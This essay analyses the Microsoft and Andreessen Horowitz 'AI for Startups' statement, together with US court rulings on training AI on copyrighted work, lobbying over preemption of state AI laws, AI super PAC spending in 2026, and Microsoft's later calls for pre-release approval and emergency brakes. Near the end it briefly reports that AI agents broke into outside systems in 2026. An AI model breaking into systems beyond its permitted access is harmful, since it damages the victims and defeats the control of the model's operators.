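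Their remedy is a "learnright", a new exclusive right that would oblige AI companies to license works before training on them. Creators would opt in. Brokers could negotiate the fees, or a clearinghouse could collect them, as ASCAP does for songwriters when radio stations play their music. Auditors would check what went into the training data, and whistleblowers who reported unlicensed use would earn rewards.

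The two sides disagree about who could afford license fees. The US Department of Justice warned that perhaps only the largest technology companies could pay, which would leave them with an oligopoly and mostly benefit old media companies with big archives. Perault expects startups to struggle with "expensive bespoke licensing agreements". Malone and Pasquale reply that small startups would pay proportionally less.

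The outcome depends on how the fee is set. A flat fee of $50 million would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but ten times the revenue of a startup that takes in $5 million. A fee of 1 percent of revenue would cost the large company $500 million and the startup $50,000. Malone and Pasquale seem to want a proportional fee, but they also want supply and demand to set the price, and a free market does not guarantee startups a proportional rate. Their example of ASCAP fits poorly with market pricing, because a federal court can set ASCAP's rates when it and a customer disagree.

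### What courts have accepted so far

As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). In a prepublication report in May 2025, the US Copyright Office said that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Office rejected the analogy between AI training and human learning, pointing out that a student may not copy a whole library to get an education.

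Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors, Judge William Alsup called the use of their books for training "transformative—spectacularly so". He accepted the comparison with human learning, and likened the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. But he did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled with authors and publishers for $1.5 billion, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

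Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He also found training highly transformative, but he decided the case on a record with no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). He rejected Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren because teaching children to write doesn't enable one person to generate countless competing books. He thought better evidence of such competition could often defeat fair use. The Justice Department has called this part of his reasoning "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). The thirteen authors who lost asked for permission to appeal in June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

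However, the first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, the Third Circuit, held on 29 September 2026 that the startup Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of Thomson Reuters' headnotes, the short summaries of legal points it writes for its Westlaw service. Ross had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which are free of copyright. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos that paired questions with good and bad answers, and drew many of the questions from the headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

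Ross is an uncomfortable case for the right to learn. The company used headnotes to teach its product which passages answer which questions, and it lost even though the product never showed a headnote to a customer. The court also took a narrower view of free "knowledge" than a developer would like, finding the headnotes creative enough to protect. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes this finding, arguing that the court misapplied merger, the rule that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

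It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. Ross's system was not generative, as the court took care to note. Kevin Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, thinks the ruling's reasoning will apply to generative AI anyway (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). But the Third Circuit's point about a shared purpose fits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot has many purposes besides replacing a newspaper.

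The case also bears on the argument about entrenchment, because copyright claims do seem to burden small companies more. Ross closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), while Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and stay in business. But a clear duty to buy licenses at a known price might be easier on small companies than years of uncertain litigation, if owners were willing to sell. Lemley and Casey had warned that companies might refuse to license their databases to competitors.

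The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, so Microsoft was already a defendant when it signed the statement. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that on 4 September 2026 Microsoft asked the court to rule that training the model behind its Copilot assistant is fair use. Microsoft is therefore relying in court on a doctrine that the statement leaves out.

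The Times argues that the two companies copied its work to build commercial substitutes, a kind of competition it says the California plaintiffs had not shown, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the newspaper. The Justice Department took the companies' side on training, in what the law firm Lowenstein Sandler believes was the federal government's first direct intervention in these cases. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, proposed a middle position in which training was probably fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, as Rijo reported. Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled by 2 November.

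Judges have accepted parts of the statement's argument. They agree that copyright does not protect facts and ideas, and both California judges accepted that a developer's purpose in copying books differs from a reader's purpose in buying them. Only Alsup endorsed the analogy with human learning. None of the judges recognized a right to learn separate from fair use, and Chhabria and the Third Circuit gave great weight to competition with the original.

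### Open data commons

Using data that nobody owns, or that the owner gives away, would avoid these disputes. The open data commons is one of the least controversial proposals in "AI for Startups", and governments were already moving that way. The OPEN Government Data Act, a 2019 US law, requires federal agencies to publish data in machine-readable form by default. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot program that began in January 2024, offers data sets and computing power, mainly to academic researchers. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a platform for training scientific models on federal data. Britain has planned a National Data Library.

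Microsoft and a16z evidently want more, since in the July 2026 letter they and the other signatories again asked policymakers to invest in shared training data. Ross's experience suggests why the form of the data matters. The company had about ten million court opinions that anyone may use, but it still needed examples of which passages answer which questions, and it used Westlaw's headnotes as a shortcut to get them.

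## The charge of an alliance between an incumbent and investors

The charge against *AI for Startups* is that a dominant company and a large investor used the interests of startups to argue against rules that would mainly have bound frontier developers. Part of this is easy to establish. The statement tends to oppose model-level regulation and cites costs to startups, although a model-level bill like SB 1047 would have applied to very few of them. No startup signed the statement. The claim that the two firms used startups as a pretext is harder to establish because it depends on their motives.

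Little criticism of the statement itself has been published. McKay liked it, Siegler found it bland, and Neowin was mainly surprised that a company so close to OpenAI would champion open-source AI. Harsher criticism had come earlier and concerned a16z's wider agenda. In July, Karpf (2024) argued in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* that a16z is an investment portfolio whose politics follow from what it owns. In his view, it wants a hands-off policy on AI because it owns AI startups, and it opposes Big Tech only where Big Tech competes with them. If he is right, an alliance with Microsoft would be unsurprising. But Karpf mentions Microsoft only as a possible buyer of startups, so his essay doesn't show what Microsoft wanted.

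### Two opposed theories of capture

There are two theories of how a large company might capture AI regulation, and they predict opposite behavior.

The heavy-rules theory is that incumbents want regulation their rivals can't afford. Suppose a license costs $10 million per model in tests and legal work. That adds 1 percent to the budget of a company spending $1 billion on a model, and 50 percent to the budget of a challenger spending $20 million. The incumbent may gladly pay that if it makes the challenger give up. a16z made this charge before November 2024 and repeated it afterwards. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, warned in Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* of regulation that could entrench Big Tech.

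The critics' charge against the statement depends on the weak-rules theory, which holds that incumbents want as little regulation as possible because they have the most to lose from it. If a new model would earn $12 billion a year, a review that delays its release by two months would cost the company up to $2 billion. Legislators are unlikely to feel sorry for a company of that size, so it talks about startups instead.

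Microsoft's conduct in 2023 fits the heavy-rules theory better. It asked for licenses, a new regulator and notice of large training runs, which a company seeking weak rules would be unlikely to do. But Smith wanted licenses only for a small class of highly capable models, and a company trying to burden startups would have wanted a lower threshold. His plan might still have protected OpenAI from its few serious rivals.

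The 2024 statement fits the weak-rules theory, since it omits all of those proposals. Microsoft's handling of SB 1047 that year fits less well. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Microsoft never formally opposed the bill, though it said it would prefer a national law. SB 1047 would probably have bound OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor, so a company determined to keep frontier developers free of regulation would have had good reason to fight the bill openly.

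Microsoft's interests had also changed between the two years. By 2024 it sold access to well over a thousand open models, and licensing that discouraged their developers could have reduced its sales. This is plausible, but if asking for licenses and not asking for them both count as evidence of capture, nothing Microsoft did could have counted against the charge, so critics need more evidence than the fact that Microsoft stood to gain.

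### Who gains from each proposal

The table gives a rough estimate of who benefits from the seven proposals. The last column covers startups with no investment from a16z and no special arrangement with Microsoft.

| Proposal | Microsoft | a16z | Other startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules aimed at misuse | Fewer duties for OpenAI, its own models and its data centers | Fewer duties for the model developers it owns shares in | Little direct gain, but some protection for the supply of open models |
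| Competition and choice | Freedom to keep its current business arrangements | More ways for its companies to reach customers | Free choice under the law, but no help in leaving a cloud provider |
| Open-source AI | More models that customers run on its cloud, but more competition for OpenAI | Cheaper inputs for its companies | Cheaper inputs |
| Open data commons | Some extra training data | Data its companies would otherwise buy | Probably the largest gain relative to their size |
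| Right to learn | Support for its position in copyright suits | Less legal risk for its companies | Less legal risk, unless they sell content or data themselves |
| Government investment and purchasing | Sales of computing, but more rivals for contracts | Contracts for its companies | A chance at contracts, if they can afford to bid |
| Skills and literacy | More customers | Easier hiring | Easier hiring |

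Microsoft sells cloud computing, which all AI startups need, so it gains from almost anything that increases their number. It also courts them. In Microsoft's *Accelerate Together* (2025), the executive Jay Parikh invited investors to work out with the company "what we can tackle with your portfolio teams". Microsoft has limited some of its help to certain startups, offering clusters of advanced chips to those from Y Combinator, a startup investor, and M12, Microsoft's own venture fund.

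Open models compete with the products of OpenAI, in which Microsoft is an investor. Microsoft's support for open models is therefore evidence against the idea that it signed the statement mainly to protect OpenAI. Self-interest more easily explains the copyright proposal, because The New York Times was already suing Microsoft.

a16z's holdings were not all small companies in garages. It had led a large investment round in Mistral in December 2023, and in 2024 it invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was raising billions of dollars to train frontier models. The firm thus owned shares in companies that model-level rules might have bound. Microsoft also took a small stake in Mistral, so the two signatories had at least one investment in common.

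The other startups do gain from some of the proposals, most clearly those on open models and data, but their interests differ. A startup that sells training data would lose customers if copyright law let developers copy data for free, and one that tests models for safety would benefit from mandatory testing. The signatories write as if all startups shared the interest of those that build products on other companies' models.

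### What "competition and choice" would leave alone

The second proposal is addressed to regulators, although it sounds like a limit on powerful platforms. In 2024 few US regulators were trying to stop startups from choosing a model. The obstacles were mostly commercial. For example, a startup could buy access to GPT-4 from OpenAI or through Microsoft's cloud, but not through Amazon's or Google's. If its data and software were on Amazon's cloud, it had to deal with a second provider or do without GPT-4.

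Nadella and colleagues don't ask anyone to change that. They add that developers should be free to choose "how to distribute and sell" their models. This freedom could help a startup avoid an app store's terms, but it could equally protect an exclusive deal such as OpenAI's decision to sell through only one large cloud company.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, was already studying such deals. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. In a report published a year later, about eleven weeks after the joint statement, its staff found that the cloud companies had received equity or rights to revenue, along with some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud, so part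 of each investment came back to the investor as sales.

FTC staff thought these partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other companies to get, make it costly for the AI developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lacked. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Two of these concerns, switching costs and the use of sensitive information, resemble the subjects of the two Access Principles commitments that the joint statement omits.

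Bloomberg reported in late November 2024 that the FTC had also opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering its cloud, software licensing, security and AI businesses. No source shows that Microsoft wrote the competition proposal with these inquiries in mind. But the proposal would have suited a company under investigation, and it offered startups much less than the Access Principles had.

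### The case for the two firms

The simplest defense is that the interests of large and small companies can overlap. Microsoft earns more when startups succeed, and startups need computing power that only a few companies can supply. Nadella and colleagues openly write that Microsoft makes investments "only a Big Tech company with our scope and size can afford". They would have little reason to draw attention to Microsoft's size if they meant to hide behind startups.

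McKay thought the partnership was powerful because it bridged a divide within the industry, and he expected both established companies and newcomers to benefit. He also feared that excessive regulation or a fragmented industry would help China. The a16z summary of Horowitz and Andreessen's election-day podcast calls for an informed debate on AI's risks and benefits, and ends with "It's time to find common ground!" The summary is friendlier than the *Little Tech Agenda*, but it doesn't explain why a16z had stopped treating Microsoft as an opponent.

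The claim about compliance costs is sound, though limited. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* describes startups pulling engineers off their product to comply with a new state law. Assigning one engineer to this work would take up a tenth of the engineering capacity of a startup with ten engineers, but a negligible share of Microsoft's.

However, that argument supports the statement's conclusion less than it seems to. Most startups build applications, so new rules on applications affect them directly, while a model-level law with a high threshold affects almost none of them. A startup worried only about paperwork might prefer SB 1047 to a new law on AI in hiring or lending. Andreessen Horowitz can reply that it wants governments to enforce existing law and add little to it, but that is an argument for less regulation in general.

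A motive does not refute an argument. If licensing would drive out startups, that is true even when an investor in startups says so. But motives matter when readers have to take a claim on trust. Although readers can check the statement's reasoning on copyright against the law, it contains no figures, examples or studies on what regulation costs a startup. The signatories' interests are therefore a good reason to look for evidence on those costs elsewhere.

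### a16z after the statement

There is no good evidence that the statement changed any policy. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the Republican Party had promised to do so in its July 2024 platform, four months before the statement. The two firms' later actions are a more useful test of the alliance.

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan. a16z advised it to regulate harms and leave model development alone, arguing that no law dictates how to build a computer. Obsolete reported that the firm also asked Congress to preempt state restrictions on model development. Neither Microsoft's submission nor the joint statement mentioned preemption, so a16z was now asking for something the two firms had never publicly agreed on.

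House Republicans went further that spring and put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Senators later tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband grants, and a state that took the money and then regulated AI could also have lost its share of a $42.5 billion program. The ban covered much more than model development, including laws on deepfakes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* called it a top priority for Meta and a16z. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July 2025.

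Microsoft's part in the lobbying is harder to establish. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft was among the companies lobbying for the ban. AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10-year ban on states regulating AI* attributed the lobbying to Incompas, a trade body, and noted that none of the companies would comment. The Guardian reported that Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, was speaking in favor of regulation at about the same time. An unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the idea came from a16z, and that the larger companies all wanted the ban but feared looking greedy. The lobbyist compared the two groups to an older and a younger brother. This account comes from a single anonymous source with an interest in the matter. If it is right, Microsoft and a16z both wanted the ban but disagreed about how to ask for it.

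The push for preemption continued in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026. a16z's *Preemption, Explained* repeats that startups lack their competitors' large legal teams.

a16z's founders also put money into elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and set out to defeat candidates who favored stricter regulation, according to Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among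 the main donors, as Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reported. Microsoft is not on that list. A rival network, Public First, had substantial backing from Anthropic and wanted stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future's biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The industry then became cautious. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

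The November results were poor for Leading the Future where the outcome was in doubt:

- In South Carolina's Senate race, two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost by about four points.
- In Montana's 1st District, it spent about $590,000 on the Republican Aaron Flint, who conceded.
- In Florida's 25th District, it spent about $260,000 on the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won.

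Most of its general election money went to safe seats, and it ended the campaign with just over $20 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses for crypto and AI super PACs in the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. These results are weak evidence of what voters think of model-level regulation, because Democrats did well almost everywhere, which hurt Republicans regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also gave a large role to anger about data centers.

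The charge of an alliance between a frontier developer's leadership and investors fits Leading the Future better than it fits the 2024 statement. Leading the Future's main donors were a16z's founders and the president of OpenAI, and its largest target was an author of a law that binds frontier developers. a16z still worked with large companies, but Microsoft was no longer its obvious partner.

### Microsoft after the statement

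Microsoft moved back toward its 2023 position. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release and expressly avoided licensing. The same month, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. The government published no standard for either decision.

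In an interview for *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026), Smith complained that the result was "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He thought the government was right to act on an urgent risk and that frontier models need assessment before release, but that officials had only an export-control tool to use. He also worried that foreign customers won't buy American AI if Washington might cut off the supply.

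By October Smith was more specific. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, reported three measures that he set out on a BBC podcast:

- an emergency brake for AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, which the model's operator and the cloud company could both use,
- a legal duty to tell victims when AI agents break into their systems, and
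- approval of frontier models by government evaluators before release, which he considered the most important.

He called voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough. Approval before release is close to the licensing that Smith proposed in 2023 and hard to reconcile with the approach that he and a16z recommended in 2024. The duty to report break-ins also covers harm that no "bad actor" intended. The heavy-rules theory can explain this return to something like licensing, since Microsoft could easily afford the reviews, but so can the fact that AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

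On 9 November Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with nine other companies and six countries. The signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, and outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the call lacks effective enforcement. The call has no deadlines, so signing it committed Microsoft to little, and Smith's proposals in October are better evidence of the company's position.

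The clearest later joint action by Microsoft and a16z is the open-weights letter of July 2026, but their agreement may be limited even there. Government approval before release would matter most for open-weight models, and the letter does not address whether a regulator should ever be able to refuse that approval.
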